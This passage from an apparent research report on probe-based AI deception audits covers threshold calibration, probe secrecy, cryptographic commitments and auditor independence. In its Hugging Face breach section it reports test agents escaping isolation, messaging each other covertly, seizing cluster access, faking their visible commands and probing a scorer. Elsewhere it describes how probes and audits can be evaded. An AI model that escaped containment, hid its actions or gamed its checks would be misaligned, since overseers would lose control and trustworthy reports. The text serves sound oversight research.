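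The thresholds meant for a 10% FPR erred in the other direction, producing too many false positives. Gao's main probe flagged 14 of 75 negative cases (18.7%), and the monitor that added information from the text flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the main probe would have flagged 14 or more only about once in 570 tries. Both sets came from one benchmark, with the same agent and attack, and only the users' tasks differed. In an audit, the calibration and audited transcripts will often differ more than that.

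The false alarm rate can also be low overall but high in one group. At the 5% threshold, a text-only monitor raised two false alarms among the 75 negatives, both in tasks that involved the messaging app Slack. That is 2.7% overall but 14.3% of the Slack cases, although two alarms are too few to show a pattern.

If the threshold fails on fresh data, the auditor can collect better negatives and set it again, but then needs another fresh set to test it. Once the threshold passes, the auditor should record a hash of it before scoring the audited transcripts. This standard pre-specification step prevents either side from moving the threshold after seeing the flags.

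### Why directions transfer better than thresholds

A probe direction only has to give deceptive transcripts higher scores than honest ones of the same kind. A threshold is a fixed number, so its error rates also depend on the overall level of the scores. Suppose honest transcripts score 0 on average and deceptive ones 3, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the honest transcripts (the FPR) and 91% of the deceptive ones (the TPR). If a new kind of conversation raises every score by 0.5, the AUROC stays at 0.98 but the FPR rises to 12.6%. If it lowers every score by 0.5, the FPR falls to 1.6% and the TPR to 80%.

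Sadhu and colleagues found this pattern with a difference-of-means probe for breaches of written rules in 20 regulatory domains, such as health privacy and finance. They applied the direction and threshold from each domain to every other domain, for 380 ordered pairs. The average AUROC fell only from 0.952 to 0.943. A threshold set for a 5% FPR in one domain gave a median FPR of 7% in the others, and 26–31% at the 95th percentile of pairs.

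Some of that spread is probably chance, since each threshold was set using at most about 100 negatives and sometimes fewer than 20. The direction also failed to transfer between regulatory data and general safety data, where AUROC fell to about 0.5. Within the regulatory domains, though, the direction clearly transferred better than the threshold.

Tehabsim and colleagues found larger shifts when they moved from curated instructions to real users' prompts. They set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, the curated set, and then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations. One published detector flagged 11.6–27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The table shows results for a linear probe, with detection rates averaged over twelve families of attack.

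| Model | FPR on real prompts, curated threshold | Attacks caught, curated threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Much of the probe's apparent detection rate came from exceeding its allowed false-positive rate (FPR). When Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold on real prompts instead of Dolly prompts, the FPR was close to 5%, but the probe caught far fewer attacks. The small number of Dolly prompts doesn't seem to be the main cause of the excess false positives, because equally small sets of real prompts gave the published detector a lower FPR. However, both detectors had other Dolly prompts in their reference or training data, which probably made the shift between Dolly and real prompts worse.

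Thresholds can also be too strict. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), 10% of ordinary text exceeded a probe's threshold, as did 12.7% of chat instructions but only 3.8% of answers full of numbers. An auditor with a threshold that strict would see few flags and might take the low count as good news.

Resetting the threshold helps only if the probe still ranks the new cases well. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) took safety probes that had AUROCs above 0.99 and tested them on pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. AUROC fell to 0.70–0.86, and with the old thresholds the probes flagged at least 48 of the 70 harmless requests. Setting new thresholds on matched pairs still left an error of 0.23 to 0.33. An auditor whose probe ranks new cases this poorly needs a better contrast set.

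### Developer, auditor or agreed rule

The developer has the best data for setting a threshold because it knows what real users ask, but it also benefits from a high threshold, which produces fewer flags. The auditor can resist the pressure to set the threshold high, but it may have only invented or public prompts as negatives, and Tehabsim and colleagues' results show how misleading those can be. An auditor that hopes to find a problem also benefits from a low threshold because it produces more flags.

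A developer and an auditor can agree on a false-positive budget of 5% and still set different thresholds, because each can calibrate on different negatives. Suppose, as before, that ordinary honest conversations score 0 on average and deceptive ones score 3, while tense but honest ones score 1. A developer that calibrates on tense conversations gets a threshold of 2.645, and an auditor that calibrates on ordinary ones gets 1.645.

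| | Developer's threshold | Auditor's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest conversations flagged | 0.4% | 5% |
| Tense honest conversations flagged | 5% | 26% |
| Deceptive conversations caught | 64% | 91% |

Both can truthfully say that they allowed 5% false alarms. They have the same freedom in choosing the unit, since allowing false alarms on 5% of turns is very different from allowing them on 5% of conversations.

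A rule agreed in advance removes most of this freedom if it covers the negatives as well as the budget. It should specify the unit, the budget, the confidence level, the source of the negatives, who labels them and how to draw them at random. It should also specify what happens if there are too few negatives or the threshold fails on fresh data. The enclave can then calculate the threshold by rank, without either side choosing it.

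The source of the negatives will probably be the hardest part to agree on. As a compromise, the developer could supply a large pool of real conversations and the auditor could draw from it at random. Someone still has to confirm that the highest-scoring ones are honest, so the auditor may need to read a few of them under confidentiality rules. If the two sides can't agree on the right mix of ordinary and tense conversations, they can calibrate on each kind separately and report both results.

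An auditor can set its own threshold even for a developer-supplied probe. It needs only the probe's scores on negative examples the auditor has chosen, at least 59 for a 5% false-positive budget or 299 for 1%. Getting these scores requires far less access than training a new probe. Setting the threshold independently won't fix a poor contrast set, but it prevents the developer from deciding the verdict through the threshold alone. If the auditor also has labelled positives, it should report the TPR at several budgets. Readers could then see a jump from 11% to 100% between two nearby thresholds.

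## Whether to keep the probe secret

A developer and an auditor can agree on every rule of an audit, including how to set the threshold, while the auditor keeps the test material secret. Secrecy makes it harder for the developer to prepare its model for the test, but it also stops everyone except the auditor from checking whether the test is good.

### What to hide, and from whom

The developer's staff could deliberately tune the model to a test they know about. Test material could also get into the training data by accident, or the model could detect a test from its input. An enclave can keep the test cases away from the staff and the training data, but not from the model, which has to process a transcript before a probe can score it. The layer, the probe direction and the threshold are never part of the input, so a model could adapt to them only through training.

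| Part of the test | What a developer could do with it | Sensible rule during the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Work on the property in general | Public |
| Contrast set | Train on the pairs, or rebuild the probe | Secret |
| Layer | Narrow the search for the probe direction | Secret if the auditor chooses it |
| Probe direction | Check which changes to the model lower the scores | Stays in the enclave |
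| Threshold | Tune the model until its scores fall just below | Public false-alarm budget, secret number |
| Scores of single cases | Work out the probe direction | Auditor only, if released at all |

The auditor has little reason to hide the concept. If a developer learns what the auditor counts as deception and makes its model less deceptive, the audit has done some good. The contrast set is the most important thing to keep secret, because anyone who has the pairs, the model's weights and the recipe for the probe can rebuild it.

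### What secrecy prevents

Companies that can practise on a test tend to do better on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. It also estimates that even limited extra data from the arena can improve a model's result on a related test set by up to 112% in relative terms.

Models can also see tests by accident. *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) examined 31 models for signs of training on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. *Double Blind Evals* describes the result as strong evidence of leakage in about half of the models. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) measured the effect directly by training dozens of models on text containing different numbers of copies of the MATH test. Scores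 rose with the number of copies and the size of the model, and improved sharply at around 100 copies.

All this evidence concerns what models write, so it only indirectly supports hiding a probe's contrast set. One stray copy of the contrast pairs in the training data would probably matter much less than a hundred, but a developer that trained on them deliberately could use as many copies as it liked.

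A developer can promise not to store the auditor's prompts, but *Double Blind Evals* points out that promises and contracts may not prevent accidental leaks. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) are more concerned that a developer who knew the test tasks could deliberately train the model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. They propose adding tamper-proof verification hardware to AI chips, partly so that an evaluator could test a model without either side seeing the other's material.

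### What secrecy does not prevent

Keeping a probe direction secret stops a developer from tuning its model against that direction. But in *Neural Chameleons*, McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) trained models to evade probes that were not used in training. A low score from a secret probe is therefore not enough to clear a model.

The auditor also needs behavioural tests, which don't depend on the model's activations, and evidence of how the developer trained the model. That evidence should cover any use of probes in training, including probes unlike the auditor's. Petrie and colleagues think their hardware could plausibly verify that a developer had not trained a model to game its evaluations, but they consider this very difficult while preserving the developer's privacy. Until such verification is possible, auditors will mostly have to rely on the developer's own training records.

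### Knowledge that only the auditor has

Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, studied a related problem mathematically. An auditor sends queries to an online platform to find out whether its decisions favour one group of people. The platform can give the auditor different answers than it gives its users. The auditor therefore checks whether the answers are fair and uses what it already knows about the task to check whether they are believable.

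A short proof shows that a platform can always pass both the fairness and believability checks if it knows what the auditor will find believable. It just has to pick answers that are both fair and believable. The proof assumes that the platform's real model is believable, so that the auditor never accuses an honest platform of lying. It also assumes that at least one believable model is fair, because otherwise the auditor could call the platform unfair without asking it anything. The analysis covers a worst case in which the platform receives all the queries at once and recognises them as an audit.

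Planted cases in a probe audit have the same weakness if the developer can recognise them and reports the scores itself, which is one more reason to run them in an enclave.

Private knowledge helps an auditor, but not always. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider an auditor with a secret set of labelled examples, who rejects the platform's answers if they differ from the labels by more than a limit, τ. A cheating platform changes as few answers as it can to look fair. The chance of catching it depends on δ, the distance between the auditor's labels and a perfectly fair set of answers. The auditor never catches the platform if δ is zero and always does if δ equals τ.

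For cases in between, the published formula subtracts a term that it should add, according to the paper's own derivation. With the sign corrected, and δ a tenth of τ, the auditor catches the platform about 20% of the time with 100 queries and 98% with 1,000. Even these figures may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that all believable models are equally likely. With many queries, almost all of those models are nearly as inaccurate as the auditor allows, so a small change pushes them over the limit. A more accurate platform could make a small change and stay within it.

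Their experiments were less encouraging. On census records and celebrity photos, platforms could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the auditor increased its queries from 100 to 5,000, the gap a platform could hide fell to zero in only one of the four cases shown, predicting whether the person in a photo was smiling. Models are very accurate at this task, so the auditor could set a strict limit. Labels for deception are much harder to get right, so an auditor who wants to catch false reports should plant clear-cut cases.

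### How a secret wears out

Exact scores for single cases give away a probe fastest. A developer can compute its model's activations on any transcript it knows, so each score gives it one equation for the unknown direction and constant. The four toy examples from the first section had scores of 1, 9, −6 and −4, which gives

3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ + b = 1

5w₁ + 3w₃ + b = 9

w₁ + 2w₂ + b = −6

w₁ + 2w₃ + b = −4

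The only solution is w = (3, 0, 1) and b = −9, which is the original probe. For a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, a developer could recover the probe from 4,097 suitable scores if the probe averaged over tokens and the developer knew which layer it used. Flags reveal less than scores, but a developer could use several thousand of them as labels to train an approximate copy.

The auditor still needs the flags to check for false alarms, so the enclave should send them only to the auditor. The software in *Double Blind Evals* allows this.

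Revealing overall results also makes a test less reliable if the auditor reuses it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how this happens in machine-learning competitions, where participants try to predict hidden labels and see a score after each attempt. An attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. After k attempts on n hidden labels, the vote's score beats chance by an amount that grows with √(k/n), even though the attacker has learned nothing about the task. The attack works even if the organiser rounds scores to steps of 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

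A developer could do something similar without meaning to. If it tries many small changes to a model, keeps the ones that lower the auditor's flag rate, and combines them, some of the improvement will apply only to the auditor's transcripts.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain why an auditor should give few answers and keep them coarse. Suppose a fresh test wrongly passes any particular bad model with probability at most β. The developer sees one of N possible answers from the test and then decides which version to submit next. Each answer leads it to submit one particular version, which the test wrongly passes with probability at most β. Adding these probabilities over the N answers gives a chance of at most N × β that the test wrongly passes the submitted version. This assumes the auditor drew the transcripts at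 random and the developer knows nothing about them except the answers.

For β = 0.1%, the limits are:

| What the developer has already seen | Possible answers | Highest chance of a wrong pass next time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.1% |
| One pass-or-fail verdict | 2 | 0.2% |
| Five verdicts | 32 | 3.2% |
| One count of flags among 1,000 transcripts | 1,001 | No guarantee |
| 19 verdicts, if the auditor retires the test at the second failure | 20 | 2% |

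These are worst cases, and the real risk will often be much lower. But a single exact count can remove the guarantee, while five verdicts preserve most of it. The last row shows how much a retirement rule helps. If the test is still in use after 19 verdicts, the developer has seen either no failures or one failure in any of 19 positions, which makes 20 possible histories. Without the rule there would be 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Dwork and colleagues use the same idea in SparseValidate, a procedure that returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of yeses.

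In a demonstration on random data, an analyst chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, partly by checking them against a test set, and then measured the resulting classifier on the same test set. The measured accuracy was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

Their solution, Thresholdout, compares the analyst's results on the training data and the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. In an audit, the developer could have its own practice set, and the enclave would normally confirm only that the secret set gave a similar flag rate.

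Blum and Hardt propose a different rule for competitions, called the Ladder. The organizer releases a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. The guaranteed limit on the error then grows with the cube root of log k instead of √k, where k is the number of attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 1,000 multiplies √k by 10 but the cube root of log k by only about 1.4. The rule would be dangerous in a safety audit, though, because the auditor would repeat the old, better result if a new version of the model were worse.

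Sharing a test also makes it less useful over time. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A developer with several auditors who use the same contrast set is like a participant with several accounts. Published verdicts on one company's model can also help another company prepare for the same test.

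Honest use may do little damage. Blum and Hardt found little sign of overfitting to the public scores in a real competition with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt is well above the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. An auditor can't count on such restraint when a company's product launch depends on the result.

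The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking discoveries by AI research agents, sets an error budget in advance and counts every audit that is started toward it, including unfinished ones. If withdrawn audits didn't count, a developer could withdraw whenever an audit seemed to be going badly and keep trying until a version passed.

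### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes in a probe only if they can examine it. Von Klinski and colleagues found a link with obedience in most published lie probes, which was possible only because other researchers had published their methods. An auditor with a secret probe could confuse disobedience with lying for years, and the developer would have no way to prove it.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, accept that private tests are harder to game, but warn that they can hide conflicts of interest and evaluators' biases. They worry especially about companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank the developers' models. To simulate this conflict, they trained one copy of a Mistral model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had GPT-4o and Claude judge both copies' replies to about 800 requests. GPT-4o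 preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time.

Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges favour their own style, but their bias figures for the two judges come from the same gap of 93 preferences, and there was no neutral judge. So Claude could be biased while GPT-4o is fair, or the other way round. The experiment does show that a ranking can depend on who does the judging, even when both evaluators act in good faith. If the test is private, outsiders can't repeat the judging to check whether it did.

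### Publish a hash, then disclose the probe

An auditor can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping the probe closed for one audit and disclosing it afterwards:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, as it would for any enclave audit.
2. The auditor publishes a hash of the complete test.
3. The auditor runs the test, and the developer receives only a coarse verdict.
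4. The auditor discloses the test to the developer, which has a fixed period to object.
5. The auditor publishes the test and the detailed results, and anyone can check the test against the hash.
6. The auditor builds a new contrast set for the next audit.

The hash serves as a cryptographic commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a commitment must reveal nothing about its content (hiding), and it must be impossible for anyone to open it later to show different content (binding).

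A hash doesn't always hide the content it was computed from. If the auditor published the hash of a layer number, the developer could hash the numbers from 1 to 80 and see which one matched. To prevent this kind of guessing, *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which uses commitments to settle disputes over model ownership, adds a long random number to the content before committing to it. The auditor keeps this number secret until disclosure.

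The hash should cover the definition, contrast set, test cases, calibration negatives, code, layer rule, threshold rule and decision rule. It can't cover the probe direction, because the enclave computes that from the developer's activations during the audit. But the data and the fitting procedure determine the direction, except for any random steps, and the auditor can fix the random seed for those in advance. The enclave can add a hash of the fitted probe to its signed report.

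The first two steps have to come before the developer sees any test material. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a certification workflow in which the model provider sees the audit data before committing to a model. The provider could then tune the model to the data and commit to the tuned version.

An auditor could also misuse commitments by publishing hashes of ten probes and later opening only the one that gave the result the auditor wanted. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* rules out retuning after the fact and leaving out failed tests, and treats a claim as inconclusive if there is no valid earlier commitment. An auditor should likewise have to open every hash it has published for an audit. Even then, a matching hash proves only that the auditor didn't change the test, and the people who examine the test after disclosure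 have to judge whether it measures deception.

Writing a new contrast set for every audit takes a lot of work, so an auditor might prefer to prepare a large pool of cases and hash each one separately. Selecting cases with random numbers from a public source can stop the auditor from picking convenient ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes earlier audit designs in which the auditor publishes a statement and later combines it with a newly released random number to draw the sample. The auditor would then disclose only the cases it used. The remaining cases would lose some of their value, because they probably resemble the disclosed ones in style and subject.

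Replacing the probe also makes results harder to compare over time, since a drop in the flag rate could come from the new contrast set instead of a better model. The auditor can run both the old and new probes for one round. If a new model scores low on the disclosed probe but not on its replacement, the developer may have tuned the model to the old test. Bansal and Maini cite a similar pattern in maths, where models did well on GSM8K but significantly worse on altered versions of its problems. The auditor should also run both probes on a model that the developer finished before the disclosure, to rule out that the gap comes from a difference between the probes themselves.

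## How independent each arrangement is

An auditor can write its own contrast set, keep it secret and replace it after every audit, and still depend on the developer for its fee, its access and its permission to publish. Independence is easier to judge in parts: who chose the test, who ran it, who controls the inputs, who may publish the results, and who selects and pays the auditor. The table shows how independent the auditor is from the developer on each part, under each of the three ways of dividing the choices behind a probe.

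| Part | Developer-supplied probe | Auditor-supplied probe, run remotely | Divided choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the test | Low | High | Fairly high, since the auditor chooses the data and threshold |
| Running it | Low | High in a sound enclave, low in a sandbox | Low, since the developer runs the code |
| Controlling the inputs | Low, unless the auditor can plant cases | High for the auditor's own cases | High for the auditor's cases, low for the developer's usage data |
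| Publishing | Low | Medium, within limits on what may leave | Medium, after the developer checks for trade secrets |
| Selecting and paying the auditor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The last row is the same in every column because a developer can pick a friendly auditor and then let it choose every detail of the test. The high rating for running the test in an enclave holds only if the developer doesn't control the enclave. That was only partly true in the pilot, which tested Google's own model on Google's cloud.

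Strength in one part of an audit doesn't always make up for weakness in another. If the developer can block publication, the public learns nothing from a well-designed probe, although people would at least know a test was planned if the auditor had published a hash beforehand. If the developer picks the transcripts, even an excellent probe may be run on the wrong ones.

### Two probes with the same blind spots

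An auditor with no ties to the developer can still build a probe that catches nothing the developer's probe missed. Suppose each probe misses 40% of deceptive transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will miss 16% of the transcripts (0.4 × 0.4), but if they miss the same transcripts, that figure stays at 40%.

For two linear probes at the same layer, the correlation between their scores is the covariance-weighted cosine that an auditor can also use to check a refitted probe:

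correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. A high value is reassuring when the auditor is checking a refit, but when the auditor wants a second opinion, it suggests that the two probes are not independent.

In the toy example from the first section, difference of means gave w₁ = (3, 0, 1) and logistic regression gave w₂ = (4, 1, 1) for the same four replies. If the three numbers in an activation vary equally and independently, Σ is the identity matrix and the correlation between the two probes' scores is 13 / √(10 × 18), or 0.97. The table shows how often both probes would miss a case if each misses 40% of cases and their scores follow bell curves.

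| Correlation among deceptive cases | Missed by both probes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.97 | 36% |
| 1 | 40% |

So an auditor that used the developer's data with a different training method might catch only about four more deceptive transcripts in every hundred.

To predict shared misses, the auditor has to calculate the covariance Σ on deceptive transcripts only. In a set that mixes honest and deceptive transcripts, any two probes that work will correlate because both give deceptive transcripts higher scores. If half the transcripts are deceptive and their average score is three standard deviations above the honest average, two probes with independent errors still have a correlation of 0.69.

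Agreement between two probes is also stronger evidence when their errors are less correlated. Suppose each probe has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 5%, and 100 of 10,000 transcripts are deceptive. One probe flags 60 deceptive transcripts and 495 honest ones, so about 11% of its flags are correct. If the errors are independent, both probes flag 36 deceptive transcripts and about 25 honest ones, so about 59% of the joint flags are correct. If the errors are identical, the second probe flags the same transcripts as the first, and the share stays at 11%.

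Switching to a different published recipe may not help much either. Most of the published lie probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested on Llama-3.3-70B failed to distinguish truth from obedience, so an auditor and a developer who picked different recipes from that list would probably share this flaw. The auditor's errors are more likely to be independent of the developer's if the auditor writes new contrast pairs that break a correlation the developer's pairs left intact.

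A low correlation is useful only if both probes work, since a random direction may be almost uncorrelated with the developer's probe and detect nothing. The formula doesn't apply if the probes read different layers or pool tokens differently. In that case, an enclave can run both probes on the same labelled transcripts and release the correlation of their scores, along with the number of known cases that only one probe caught.

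### Evidence that the audited company produced

Financial auditors have long had to work with records their clients prepared. AS 1105, the audit evidence standard of the US regulator PCAOB, and ISA 500, its international counterpart, both allow this. But the auditor has to evaluate whether the information is reliable enough, including its accuracy and completeness. Both standards also generally treat evidence from independent sources, or evidence the auditor obtained directly, as more reliable than evidence from inside the company.

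By this standard, a developer-supplied probe is acceptable evidence once the auditor has tested it. Accuracy is simpler to test, because an auditor with the weights and activations can recompute the scores. To test completeness, the auditor has to pick entries at random from a record outside the developer's results, such as a full log of conversations, and check whether each one appears among the scored transcripts. If the developer left out 5% of the conversations, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one omitted conversation. The auditor also needs some assurance that the log itself is complete.

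A company may also refuse to hand over the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences if a company refuses access without adequate justification, citing the financial standards ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents. Those standards are somewhat milder, since an auditor that can't get enough evidence normally qualifies its opinion or declines to give one, without concluding that the accounts are wrong. An AI auditor that can't get activations could similarly report that it couldn't test for unstated deception. That would be fairer than calling the model deceptive, and the developer still wouldn't get a clean result.

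### What happened when pollution auditors stopped working for the polluter

The best experimental evidence on who should select and pay an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

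The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

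The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system to measure false reporting. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as meeting the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

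The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the reformed plants, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors.

Under the old system, regulators could already strip an auditor of its licence for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. So formal rules like these may do little if the client still chooses and pays the auditor. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor.

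The results may not carry over directly to AI. Engineers can remeasure a factory's smoke with the same instruments, but nobody has an instrument that reliably measures whether a model is deceptive. There are also few frontier developers and few organisations able to audit them, so random assignment would offer little choice. Repeat checks seem easier to copy. A second auditor could relabel a random fifth of the transcripts and rerun the first auditor's code. If the first auditor had misreported five results, and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance of rechecking at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

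### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under, so readers can judge each part of their independence.

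The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six of these were very similar to questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training.

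OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The investigation covered neither the messages nor the access to the cluster.

The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research system. OpenAI (2026) had said in late July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted research access to it. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, so the restriction didn't put outsiders at a disadvantage. But the restriction ruled out new experiments on the model, including probes.

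OpenAI supplied the evidence, which eventually came to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. It first supplied only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by the simpler rule of whether they mentioned the agents' main message board.

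The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This kind of completeness test, which a financial auditor might run, is good at finding accidental gaps. It would be weaker against a deliberate omission from both sets of records, because both came from OpenAI.

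The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had at least once run a different command from the one it appeared to run. The investigators found only small tests of this technique but could not rule out that some agents had altered more. An auditor of capable models may therefore need protection from the model as well as from the developer.

To review so much material, the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They say the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. OpenAI did not charge for this use, which METR values at about $400,000, and METR took no payment for the investigation.

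OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms. It limited the public report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. But the investigators could state at the top of the public report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that they could not describe, and they wrote that it had not. Any auditor whose client can edit its report should ask for the same right.

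METR refused payment, but it says that its work still depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that these concerns affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

The investigators reached conclusions that differed from OpenAI's account. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The investigators found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many already had the answer but thought the scorer might reject it. OpenAI also described this concern in its August account, but still listed the search for solutions as a main reason for the break-in. The difference is modest, but it suggests that the investigators weren't just repeating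 what OpenAI had told them.

Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation and cite its limits as a sign that auditors' authority remains unsettled even after a serious incident. OpenAI also worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its understanding, but CrowdStrike was OpenAI's adviser. Goyal and colleagues add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which defines critical incidents narrowly. OpenAI invited the investigators voluntarily.

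### Assurance levels

Readers of an audit need a quick way to tell how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this. They are separate from Charnock and colleagues' three levels of model access.

| Level | Typical length and access | Can detect | May miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mainly through queries | Glaring gaps and easily triggered dangers | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
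| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with some access to internals, documents and staff | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and records | Most concealment | Collusion or compromised monitoring | Several million a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with verification of the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million a year |

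The cost estimates are very uncertain. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. It described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. Several of its many authors work for organisations that audit AI companies, so they have both experience of the market it describes and an interest in it.

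The levels describe audits of whole companies, so a single probe result can't establish one, but they help to compare how independent the probe arrangements are. An auditor that only repeats the score from a developer's probe is relying on the company's word, as auditors largely do at AAL-1. Recomputing the score, asking for the rejected probes and planting new cases are closer to the work expected at AAL-2, where auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and may examine the model's internals. A probe in the developer's sandbox also fits AAL-2, because at that level the auditor assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it.

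Attested enclaves are an AAL-4 method, but running one test in an enclave doesn't make an audit AAL-4, because the company could still be running another model elsewhere. An auditor that advertised "hardware-verified" results without mentioning this would be overstating the assurance they provide.

Requirements for the auditor's independence are stricter at higher levels. At AAL-1, standard disclosure of conflicts of interest is enough. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, and limits the auditor's dependence on any one client. At AAL-3, the auditor's funding must come from someone other than the audited company. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, regulators and an industry levy as possible sources, but doesn't recommend any yet because there is little evidence on which works best.

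AAL-4 requires several teams to verify the results with no shared dependencies. For probes, training data should count as a dependency. Two teams with separate funding could still miss the same deceptive transcripts if both trained their probes on the same published contrast set.

### The case for evaluators inside the company

Some people prefer placing evaluators with extensive access inside AI companies to relying on outsiders who see very little. Goyal and colleagues describe a spectrum from a few embedded evaluators with significant access to a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Even a fully independent auditor may find nothing without the right information.

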